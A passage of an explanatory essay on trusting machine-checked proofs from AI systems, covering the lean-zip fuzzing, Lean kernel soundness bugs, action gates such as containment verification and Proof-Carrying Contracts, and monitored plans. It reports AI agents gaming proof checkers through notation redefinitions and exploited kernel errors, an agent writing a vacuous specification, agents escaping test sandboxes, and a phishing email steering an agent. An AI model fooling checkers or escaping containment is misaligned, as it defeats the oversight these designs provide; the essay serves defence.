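(Function names are shortened here.) In words, compressing and then decompressing data smaller than 1 gigabyte gives back the original. De Moura describes the limit as a by-product of how the AI built the proof, which used "fuel", a cap on the number of steps. By June 2026, Lean's developers were presenting a version of the theorem that replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

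The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file from somewhere else. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so it would hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged.

*Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan fuzzed the library in April 2026, running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the test would not learn that the code was verified and give up, and also removed the optional links to the original C library. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib, and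 used several tools that detect memory errors.

After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code. It had found two bugs elsewhere.

- The Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses while it runs, contained a buffer overflow. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program then writes far more data than the reserved memory can hold.
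- The archive parser, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files, crashed on a file of 156 bytes. The file's header gave a compressed size of several exabytes, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this comparison.

The runtime bug affected every version of Lean released up to then. It involved the kind of assumption about machine arithmetic that Hoare, in 1969, wanted programmers to state as a precondition. The parser bug is easier to explain, since nobody had proved anything about the parser.

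#### Does the test count against the proof?

Some programmers objected that the title of Gopinathan's article implies a flaw in the proof, when the flaw was in the runtime, and argued that people who discuss formal verification should be precise about this. Others replied that lean-zip is a tool for handling compressed files, and that the tool had bugs. Gopinathan's conclusion was closer to the objectors' view than the title suggests, since Gopinathan calls the clean result for the verified code the remarkable finding and places both bugs outside what the proofs cover.

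The objectors are right about the theorem. No execution produced a counterexample to it, and the 1-gigabyte limit played no part in either bug. But a recipient runs the whole program, including the parser and the runtime. The runtime bug violated an assumption of the proof, so the guarantee would not have held for a program that triggered it. A contract would include a clause about the runtime and list the parser as a part of the program with no theorem, regardless of who was liable for the damage. The parser's lack of a theorem is easy to miss. Gopinathan's article first counts archive handling as verified code, and only later explains that its source file contains no theorems.

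The absence of memory faults is also weaker evidence for the proof than it seems. The main theorem is about the output data, but the fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean's type system prevents many of these errors in any program, verified or not. The test is therefore at least as much evidence for using Lean as for the agents' proofs.

Others consider mistaken specifications a bigger problem than the runtime. In bumbledraven's discussion thread about the article, a programmer who had also found bugs in proved code said the bugs were usually subtle errors in the specification.

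### Compilers and runtimes

Necula and Lee's proofs are about machine code, so their recipient doesn't have to trust a compiler. A Lean theorem is about a Lean definition. Before the program can run, Lean's compiler usually translates the definition into C, and a C compiler translates that into machine code. The recipient's contract needs a clause for each translation and another for the runtime.

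A verified compiler can discharge some of these clauses. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve what a program does. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. As Gopinathan recounts, they found no bugs in the verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. Fonseca and colleagues later found the same pattern in verified distributed systems.

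A contract's assumptions can include even a compiler setting. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes how the company Runtime Verification used AI systems to rewrite a Linux parser for video devices in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The team gave both versions the same inputs to confirm that they behaved alike. The results differed in a buffer size whose calculation could exceed the range of a 32-bit number. The Linux developers compile the kernel with an option that makes such a number wrap round, but the team had compiled its copy of the C code without it. With the option on, the difference disappeared, and 54,019 test runs showed no others. Klaus therefore claims equivalence only with the C code as Linux compiles it.

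The two versions now calculated the same buffer size, but for some inputs it was still far too small, or even zero. A new program that has been shown to match an old one also has the old one's mistakes.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits announced a similar disagreement inside Lean (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). A function for extracting part of a text gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean can optionally run compiled code and accept the answer as a step in a proof. The researchers combined the two results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report.

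The fault was outside the kernel, and it was visible in the proof's axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for the false proof contained an extra one that represents trust in the compiler. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that Anthropic's proof of the same theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

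For someone who runs verified code, though, this kind of bug can do harm without leaving that sign. Suppose a program uses the faulty function, and its proof relies only on the function's logical definition. The proof is valid and its axiom list is clean, but the compiled program may not behave as the theorem states. Only testing the compiled program, or proving something about the machine code, would reveal the difference.

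Some developers therefore skip part of the translation. SampCert, a Lean library for protecting private data, relies on its own tool instead of Lean's compiler to turn definitions into runnable code. A zkSecurity researcher has AI agents write assembly code directly and prove it correct in Lean, which is close to Necula and Lee's original method.

### Errors in the proof checker

All of this depends on the kernel rejecting false proofs. In the summer of 2026, several people showed that Lean's kernel sometimes accepted them. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted, computer-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited an error in the kernel. Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days later as issue 14576. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released version 4.32.2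 the same day.

The false proof passed nearly every check a careful recipient would have made. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same error to prove that 0 = 1. Lean listed no axioms for this proof, even at its strictest setting, and leanchecker, a tool that replays finished proofs, accepted it too. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the error could also defeat comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

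Independent checkers did only slightly better. According to de Moura's postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not share the Lean kernel's error but had an unrelated one, which its developers had just fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same error as Lean because its developers had copied the relevant part of the official design.

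This was one of several such errors that summer. The table combines it with others that Lean's developers fixed in July and August.

| Error and date of the fix | Accepted false proofs or was vulnerable | Rejected them or was unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel error, 22 July | Official kernel | Comparator |
| Issue 14576, 28 July | Official kernel, leanchecker, comparator, lean4lean, week-old nanoda | Current nanoda |
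| Error in recognising propositions, 21 August | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Error in remembering earlier comparisons, 21 August | Official kernel | Nanoda |
| Memory corruption in the runtime, 21 August | Official kernel, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | Nanoda and other kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |

AI systems helped find several of these errors. OpenAI's internal models discovered the one about earlier comparisons, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two false proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other proof assistants, including the long-established Isabelle, have had such errors too.

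Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent program had not been sufficient against issue 14576. De Moura argued that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed different errors in two programs, but that recipients need current versions of both. They disagree about how likely two errors are to coincide. An accidental false proof would be extremely unlikely to pass two checkers because of separate errors, but an AI system that searches for anything the checkers will accept could find one that does. Kumar thinks the timing of the two errors was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Recipients have good reason to use more than one checker, because a second makes a false proof harder to construct and no single checker in the table would have caught everything.

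Lean's developers advised users who might receive malicious proofs to upgrade both Lean and nanoda. Brossard added that organisations with security-critical proofs should recheck them on the corrected kernel. A recipient can recheck a proof only if the producer supplied the proof itself, rather than just a certificate that somebody else had checked it, and the recipient kept it.

### A procedure for recipients

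A recipient should first read the theorem and every definition it uses. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. It helps to look for a useless program that would satisfy the theorem, like the compressor that changes nothing, and to write down which inputs the theorem excludes. For the tank, the waterworks should check whether the theorem defines "level" as the height of the water or as the gauge reading.

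Having the recipient write the theorem is safer still, as in proof-carrying code. Comparator lets the recipient put the theorem statement in one file and specify which axioms the proof may use, while the producer supplies the proof in another file, as the settings listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* show.

The next step is to list the axioms. Any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones belongs in the contract as an assumption, with a reason for accepting it. An axiom that represents trust in the compiler may be acceptable, but a placeholder for a missing proof is not. A clean list is necessary but not sufficient, since the list for issue 14576 was clean.

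The recipient should then recheck the proof from the source files, on a machine that holds nothing else of value. A Lean project can contain programs that run while Lean builds it, and some of the false proofs depended on this. Lean's manual treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as potentially malicious and recommends checking it with comparator. Lean's *Comparator* page says the tool can run nanoda as well as the official kernel, and the results in the table above are a reason to add lean4lean. The contract should record the version of each checker, so that the recipient knows which proofs to recheck when someone finds another error in a checker.

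De Moura argues that the company that supplies the AI system should not also supply the verification, because it would have a conflict of interest. A small waterworks that has to hire someone to do the verification should keep this conflict in mind.

Finally, the recipient needs to test whatever the proof leaves out. A good place to start is a list of source files without theorems, which in lean-zip's case would have led testers straight to the archive parser. The tests should use the compiled program, with the same compiler options and on the same kind of machine as in normal use. For the tank, the most important unproved part is the code that fetches the gauge reading. If that code returns 0 when the gauge's cable comes loose, the effect is the same as if the gauge were stuck at a low reading. A technician can check this in a minute by unplugging the cable.

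## Releasing actions one at a time through a gate

The waterworks could check the tank program before installing it because the program was finished. Suppose instead that the AI system stays in its sandbox and sends out one pump command an hour. Each command may depend on what the AI system has just read, including messages from people who want to misuse the pump, so nobody can examine the commands in advance.

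The recipient can guard the boundary with a gate, a program that lets an action through only if a stated check succeeds. The contract then needs no clause about the AI system's intentions, which nobody would know how to verify. Two designs from 2026 work this way. In containment verification, the builders prove once that the gate blocks every forbidden action. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the AI system must supply a proof with every action it requests.

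### Proving that the gate blocks every forbidden action

An AI model affects the world through an agent framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling another program. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, propose to verify the framework and leave the model out of the proof. They write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The code doesn't specify how the procedure chooses this value, so the verifier has to show that the framework is safe for every possible action.

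For the tank, `Action` could have two values, "on" and "off". At the start of each hour, the AI system chooses one and the gate applies this rule:

- if the level is above 4.5 metres, leave the pump off;
- if the level is below 1.4 metres, run the pump;
- otherwise, do what the AI system chose.

Under the contract's original assumptions, the level rises by at most 0.5 metres in an hour with the pump on, and falls by at most 0.4 metres with it off. If the gauge is exact, a level that starts between 1 and 5 metres therefore stays in that range, even if the AI system is trying to empty the tank.

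Moon and Varshney treat a rejected action as having no effect. That suits a request to read a file, but not a pump command, because the tank's level changes whether or not the pump runs. The rule therefore replaces a dangerous command with its opposite.

#### The theorem and its proof

Each step of the framework has four parts: the state s before the step, the action a the AI system chose, the event e the framework emits at its boundary, and the state s′ afterwards. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition that each step either meets or breaks. The tank's policy allows the event "pump on" only if the level in s is at most 4.5 metres, and "pump off" only if it is at least 1.4 metres.

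The proof uses two models of the framework. The abstract model M contains only what the policy needs, while the concrete model I describes the actual program in detail. For example, M might store the level in metres, while I stores a gauge reading in centimetres and includes a log. Each model has its own version of the policy, Π_M or Π_I. The theorem has two assumptions.

1. M meets Π_M at every step, for every sequence of actions.
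2. I refines M. This means that
   - the initial states of I and M match;
   - whenever I takes a step from a state that matches a state of M, M can take a step with the same action, emit a matching event and end in a matching state;
   - whenever a step of M meets Π_M, the matching step of I meets Π_I.

It follows that I meets Π_I at every step, whatever AI system supplies the actions. Any AI system running with I chooses some sequence of actions. Since the initial states match, M can follow the first step of I using the same action, then the second, and so on, which produces a run of M. That run meets Π_M throughout because the first assumption covers every sequence of actions, and so the run of I meets Π_I. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chose its actions, so the theorem still holds if a more capable system replaces it.

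#### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. They gave it an interface with four types of action and a policy with three rules. An agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

AI systems wrote the specifications, models and proofs. Each of four runs on two example agents used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny verified each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and compiled the verified code into Python. Given a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

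An AI system that writes its own specification may write one that is too easy to satisfy. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the program's code from the AI system while it derived the safety property, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. They also made two broken versions of each proof, one with its main invariant emptied and one with a plausible error added, and required Dafny to reject both.

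For comparison, Moon and Varshney repeated the work with the code visible. One example agent had effects that matched no field in their template of safety properties. The AI system left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field was vacuously true, and every check passed even though the rule restricted nothing. The precaution for contracts with empty assumptions would also help here. Someone would need to show a run in which the field is not empty. Moon and Varshney propose a check of this kind but have not yet added it.

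#### Effects outside the interface

The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney need a further assumption, which they call effect exclusivity: every effect the agent can have on the outside must pass through the framework's interface and appear in the model as an event. If the pump also accepts commands over the office network, and the AI system can reach that network, the tank can overflow even though the theorem is still true.

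The trusted base includes Dafny's verifier and compiler, the policy, and the code that turns the model's raw output into a value of type `Action`. It does not include the AI model or its training.

The guarantee is more useful when the interface is narrower. If the AI system can choose only "on" or "off", it cannot choose a harmful action that the designers overlooked. If the interface also let it run any command on the computer, the proof would guarantee little, because that single action could do almost anything.

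The method cannot check whether a text is true, because a policy can refer to actions, their arguments, events and states, but not to what the text means. If the AI system also sends the operator an hourly note, the gate can control who receives it but cannot check whether it is accurate.

### Requiring a proof for each action

A policy in containment verification specifies which actions the gate allows. Somebody must still show that those actions have acceptable results, as the calculation with 1.4 and 4.5 metres did for the tank. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that this can be the hardest part. For example, it is easy to define a car crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one. In their design, the parties state only the conditions that must remain true. The AI system then proves that each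 action it proposes will keep them true. This applies the idea of proof-carrying code to single actions.

#### The travel contract

Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's AI agent does the work, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every instant:

- the agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees;
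- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, which both parties choose when they sign. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox whose gate checks proofs. The Airlock also holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the fee when the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

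The Airlock keeps a record of spending, disclosures, bookings and ratings, which is the formal state s. C(s) means that s meets all the clauses. The agent may see only part of the state. Each tool, such as the one for booking a hotel, comes with a model that lists every state a call might lead to, including states that occur while the call is still running. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that the agent must prove, called the obligation. For every state that meets the clauses and looks to the agent like the current one,

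1. the model allows at least one outcome of the call;
2. every outcome that the model allows meets the clauses.

Without the first condition, the agent could request a call for which the model has no outcomes, and the second condition would hold vacuously.

#### An accepted call and a rejected one

Suppose the agent has spent nothing, and Hotel Aurora has a recorded rating of 8. The agent asks to book a room there for the first night at 900 euros. In the model, the hotel can accept or refuse. If it refuses, the agent has committed nothing. If it accepts, the agent has committed 900 euros, which is below 2,000, and the only hotel on the record has a rating above 7. Neither outcome sends the passport anywhere. Both outcomes therefore meet the clauses, the agent can prove this, and the Airlock makes the booking.

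Next, the agent downloads its email and finds a message that claims to be from the visa office and asks it to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent believes the message and asks to send the passport there. The model of the sending tool allows an outcome in which that address has received the passport. The address isn't the consulate's, so this outcome breaks the second clause and the obligation is false. A sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement, so the agent can't send the passport, whether or not the Airlock detects the fraud.

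The Airlock should write the obligation, not the agent. According to *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for working with Lean proofs, Lean's custom notation and other features create many ways for a file to compile without proving the intended statement. For example, an agent could redefine the notation so that the text of the obligation meant only "true". Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited notation changes in a system that accepted Lean proofs. They recommend building the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, where the agent's notation has no effect.

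#### Changes while the agent looks for a proof

The world keeps changing while the agent works on a proof, so the Airlock runs its own control step between calls. In the travel contract, this step tracks the deadline and returns the family's money in time. For the tank, it could operate the pump whenever the AI system had no acceptable command ready.

The agent has to state how many control steps its proof allows for, and the proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. Suppose the tank's level is 4.3 metres and must stay below 5, and the agent wants to run the pump for an hour. Each control step lasts 15 minutes, and the agent's model allows for the pump to be running during it. If the proof allows for one step, the level could reach 4.425 metres after that step and 4.925 after the requested hour, so a proof exists. If it allows for two steps, the level could reach 4.55 metres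 and then 5.05, so no proof exists. Allowing for more steps gives the agent more time but leaves it with fewer actions that it can prove safe.

### From the Airlock's record to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees from seven assumptions. The failures in the table are hypothetical.

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | Every statement whose proof the checker accepts is true | An error in the checker lets through a false proof about the fraudulent address |
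| A2, coverage | The tool models include every state that the Airlock's record can reach | After a timeout, the booking tool commits the money twice, but its model allows for only one payment |
| A3, initialisation and control | The control step starts the contract only in a state that meets the clauses, and never breaks them itself | The contract starts when the agency has already committed 2,100 euros |
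| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, once and in time | Somebody changes the passport's recipient between the check and the call |
| A5, fidelity | The record remains a true description of the world | The payment provider charges more than the limit on the record |
| A6, adequacy | If the record is true and meets the clauses, the world is safe | The clauses leave out the visa fee, which the family wanted to keep within the 2,000 euros |
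| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent finds another way to send email |

The errors in Lean's kernel violated A1. Such errors are more dangerous here than for released code because the agent can keep submitting proofs for as long as the contract lasts. The case for using several checkers is therefore even stronger for the Airlock.

#### Fidelity and adequacy defined

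Ciliberto and colleagues define fidelity and adequacy using w for the actual condition of the world and s for the recorded state. The relation ρ(w, s) holds when s is a true description of w. The description can be incomplete or cautious. For example, a record that gives an upper limit on spending is true of any actual spending up to that limit.

Fidelity requires the description to be true when the contract starts and to stay true during every operation. If ρ(w, s) holds at the start of a call or control step that its model covers, then ρ(w′, s′) must hold for every world w′ and state s′ that the operation can lead to at any moment while it runs.

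Adequacy requires that for every w and s,

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w),

where Safe(w) is the protection that the parties want, expressed as a condition on the world. There is a similar requirement for the goal: if the record is true and meets the formal goal, the family must really have its rooms and its visa.

For the tank, w is the water level and s is the gauge reading. If the gauge is accurate to 0.1 metres, ρ(w, s) means the two differ by at most 0.1 metres. Suppose Safe(w) means the level is between 1 and 5 metres. Then a clause that keeps the reading between 1.1 and 4.9 metres is adequate. A gauge that sticks breaks fidelity, because the level moves away from the reading while the clause still appears to hold.

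The travel budget needs more care, because a hotel may charge the family some time after the agent books the room. For each payment, the record contains the most that the hotel may charge. The payment tool writes this limit on the record first, and only then asks the payment provider to authorise the payment. Fidelity means that for every payment,

amount charged ≤ limit authorised ≤ limit on record.

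The clause keeps the sum of the recorded limits at or below 2,000 euros, so the charges cannot total more than 2,000 either. If the tool waited for a receipt before updating the record, the hotel could meanwhile charge money that the record didn't show. The bound on charges also depends on the payment provider never letting a hotel exceed its limit. If the provider tolerates small excesses, the tool has to add the tolerance to the recorded limit.

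A booking confirmation can mean that the hotel confirmed the room on Monday, which stays true even if the hotel cancels on Tuesday, or that the hotel is still holding the room, which does not. Whoever writes the contract has to decide which of these the record means. The second is more useful to the family, but it requires a commitment from the hotel.

#### The world-safety theorem

The theorem states that under A1 to A6, Safe(w) holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction on the operations the Airlock runs.

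1. When the contract starts, the state meets the clauses by A3 and describes the world truly by A5.
2. Suppose that an operation begins in such a state. If it is a control step, every outcome that its model allows meets the clauses, by A3.
3. If it is a call by the agent, A4 ensures that the Airlock has accepted a proof of the obligation for this call, and A1 ensures that the obligation is true. Every outcome that the model allows therefore meets the clauses.
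4. By A2, the model includes every state that actually occurs while the operation runs, so C(s) holds throughout.
5. By A5, ρ(w, s) also holds throughout.
6. By A4, the next operation begins where this one ended, so steps 2 to 5 apply again.
7. C(s) and ρ(w, s) therefore hold at every instant, and by A6, so does Safe(w).

The first four assumptions are enough to show that the record always meets the clauses. Fidelity and adequacy are needed only to draw conclusions about the world from the record. An examiner who has checked the proofs, the models and the Airlock's code therefore still has to investigate the payment provider and the hotels.

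The theorem guarantees that nothing forbidden happens, but the trip may still not be booked, either because the agent can't find a proof or because no suitable hotel has a room. In that case the Airlock begins the refund by the deadline, but the refund arrives only if the bank completes the transfer.

### Isolation as an assumption

The proof above doesn't use isolation, but isolation affects whether anyone can establish the other assumptions. A2 and A5 cover everything that can happen while an operation runs. Without isolation, this includes anything else the agent does during that time. Suppose the agent can charge the family's card directly and spends 2,500 euros while a control step is running. There are three possibilities.

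- The record doesn't change, so it no longer describes the world, and fidelity fails.
- The record changes to show 2,500 euros, which breaks the budget clause during a control step. Either the step's model left out this state, and coverage fails, or the model included it, and the control step doesn't preserve the clauses.
- Somebody defines ρ so loosely that the old record still counts as true. A state that meets the clauses then describes an unsafe world, and adequacy fails.

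If the designers wrote models that allowed for anything an agent might do, and every call could then end in a breach, no obligation would be true and the gate would reject everything.

A7 avoids this problem by requiring the agent to affect the world, the record and any running tool only through the calls that the Airlock selects. A tool may receive only the input in the call, which the agent cannot change once the tool is running. If this holds, whatever can happen during an operation could also have happened with the agent switched off. The designers can therefore study each tool without any agent present, and the results apply to every agent, including a malicious one.

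Effect exclusivity in containment verification is nearly the same assumption, and both designs usually rely on a sandbox to secure it. Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) report that AI agents left test environments in 2026. Moon and Varshney note that engineers audit commonly used sandboxes but haven't formally verified them. They also note that Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, had existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it. A gate's contract should therefore list isolation as an assumption and name the sandbox software and version it relies on.

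A sandbox can also have an opening that its designers intended. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, even if the gate checks every tool call. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, so the company at least doesn't receive those.

### A trip that meets every clause

Suppose the agent books Hotel Aurora in Rome for the first night at 900 euros, then a hotel in Oslo for the second night and one in Athens for the third, at 500 euros each. Each hotel has a rating of at least 7, and the total is 1,900 euros. The passport has gone only to the consulate, which has granted the visa. Every clause holds, and the agent can prove the goal, because the goal requires a booking for each night but doesn't mention a city. The Airlock therefore pays the agency its 300 euros for an impractical trip. Ciliberto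 and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

Formal adequacy can hold even here, because the clauses do imply Safe(w) if Safe(w) covers only spending, the passport and the ratings. The family's mistake was to leave the location out of Safe(w) and the goal. Adequacy in the everyday sense therefore requires both a proof that the clauses secure Safe(w) and a human judgement that Safe(w) and the goal include everything that matters. To help with that judgement, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that another AI system could search for trips that comply with the contract but look wrong, and show them to the family before it signs.

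The ratings are a different kind of weak point. The clause refers to the recorded rating, and a hotel can write its description to impress the language model that gives the ratings. The Airlock records the first rating and returns it again for the same evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one, but the recorded rating can still be wrong.

Incomplete rules can let many unsafe actions through, as a test of a simpler gate suggests. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) used Lean to check conditions on an agent's file operations in a sandbox. The gate blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions injected in the experiment, short of the 95 percent target set in advance, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. The gate blocked none of the legitimate destructive actions. It missed a third of the unsafe actions because its rules lacked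 some conditions, which can be identified from the log of missed actions.

### Choosing between the designs

| | Containment verification | Proof-Carrying Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The gate's designers write a policy on actions | The parties state what must remain true, and the Airlock derives the condition for each call |
| Who finds the proof | The gate's designers, once | The AI system or a separate prover, for every call |
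| Cost before use | 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run for PocketFlow, and more for wider interfaces | Writing the clauses and tool models, and proving the control step safe; nobody has published figures |
| Cost of each action | Applying the policy | Finding and checking a proof; nobody has published figures |

The second design gives the AI system more freedom. A fixed policy of at most 600 euros a night would keep three nights within 2,000 euros, but it would reject the first booking, at Hotel Aurora for 900 euros, even though two more nights at 500 euros each would keep the total within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if a gate uses the same models and the same view of the state, and never lets an unsafe call through, then every call it allows also satisfies the obligation. No such gate can therefore allow a call that Proof-Carrying Contracts would reject, provided that the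 AI system finds the proof. Finding it may be difficult, because no general procedure can decide every obligation, and a proof that arrives after too many control steps is useless.

Moon and Varshney checked their main theorems by computer in Dafny, and Ciliberto and colleagues checked theirs in Lean. These proofs take the assumptions about sandboxes, hotels and payment providers as given. The machine-checked work also covers a particular framework, PocketFlow, although the model of it leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware faults.

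Ciliberto and colleagues have published code along with their proofs, but they haven't evaluated the design in practice. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the process adds. It should also count completed tasks, since a gate could get a perfect safety record by rejecting every request.

A related system, described in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), goes further in this respect. It is an agent framework written in Lean, with a theorem about the program that actually calls the language model. The theorem establishes limits on how secret or untrusted data can influence an agent's behaviour. In a simulated banking test, the agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as a leading alternative whose policy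 checks were switched off. This shows that an agent can do useful work under machine-checked restrictions, but not that agents can find a new proof for every action, because the framework doesn't require one.

The first design is better for the tank. Running the pump is provably safe exactly when the level is at most 4.5 metres, and leaving it off is provably safe exactly when the level is at least 1.4 metres. The three-line rule therefore allows every command that the AI system could prove safe, so asking for a proof each hour would add work without allowing any more commands. Hotel bookings are different, because whether one is acceptable depends on what the agent has already spent and on ratings that nobody knew when the parties signed.

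## Releasing plans and monitoring whether their assumptions hold

A gate checks each command when the AI system sends it. A plan fixes all its commands in advance, so the recipient can examine the whole plan before any command is carried out, but the later commands don't adjust to what happens in the meantime. For as long as the plan runs, the proof that it is safe therefore relies on a world model, a formal description of how the surroundings behave.

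### A pump schedule with a time limit

Suppose the AI system delivers a schedule for the water tank that keeps the pump off for the first hour, runs it for the second, and continues alternating hourly. The tank starts at 3 metres, and the four clauses of the original contract hold.

1. With the pump off, the level falls by 0.1 to 0.4 metres in an hour. With the pump on, it rises by 0.2 to 0.5 metres.
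2. Each pair of hours therefore changes the level by between −0.2 and +0.4 metres.
3. After five pairs, the level is between 2 and 5 metres. The pump is off in the eleventh hour, which ends with the level between 1.6 and 4.9 metres.
4. The pump runs in the twelfth hour. If the level was 4.9 metres and demand is at its minimum, the water passes 5 metres after 12 minutes.

The schedule is provably safe for 11 hours, but the tank can overfill in the twelfth. If demand stayed at its maximum instead, the level would drop below 1 metre in the nineteenth hour.

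A better schedule would gain little. Demand can vary by 30 cubic metres an hour, which widens the range of possible levels by 0.3 metres every hour. The safe range is only 4 metres wide, so no fixed schedule can be proved safe for longer than 13 hours and 20 minutes. The hourly program has no such limit because it takes a new reading before each decision, which keeps the uncertainty from building up.

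The recipient can ask for a new plan, based on a new reading, before the 11 hours are over. It can also run the schedule behind the previous section's gate, which would overrule the schedule at 4.9 metres and keep the pump off. Both remedies work only while the world model is correct.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the safety of powerful AI systems on proofs of this kind. Besides a world model, it needs a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system's outputs meet the specification according to the world model. For the tank, the world model consists of the contract's clauses, and the specification is that the level stays between 1 and 5 metres. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of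 harm.

Critics object that nobody can prove safety in an open world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that the world is not such a system. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that certain internal faults would not make the program fail, but it did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

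Dickson's harder example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, the buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

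Supporters reply that a world model has to include everything that could happen, but doesn't have to predict exactly what will. The proof about the tank works without a prediction of the town's demand because demand stays within the stated limits. For the virus, they suggest asking only whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell. The machine would then refuse every sequence whose proteins might do so, including some useful gene therapies. Supporters concede that the approach suits electrical grids better than chatbots, since no model could cover everything people might do with a chatbot's answers.

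This reply works where somebody knows a limit and can defend it, but it doesn't show that such limits exist for the most dangerous uses. Answering the narrower question about the virus would still require a reliable model of how proteins interact, and the answer wouldn't cover harm that doesn't begin with a virus entering a cell. AI systems have become far better at writing proofs since 2024, but that skill doesn't supply the facts about proteins that such a model needs. Dickson expected the improvement and said the difficulty was in the modelling.

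The second part of the reply is to limit the damage in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over when they disagree. The operators can also approve the AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless they have verified it again. Suppose the chance of an event outside the model is at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour. The chance of such an event during a 10-hour plan is then at most 0.1 percent, but the same calculation for a year gives an upper bound of 88 percent, which is too loose to be much use.

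A contract's guarantee is conditional, so the recipient uses a monitor to check whether the condition still holds. Some critics object that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee. Dickson allows that we may get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods, and a monitored plan with a short horizon offers little more than that. The value of such a plan depends on what the monitor can detect and whether the backup can act in time.

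### Deriving a monitor from a proof

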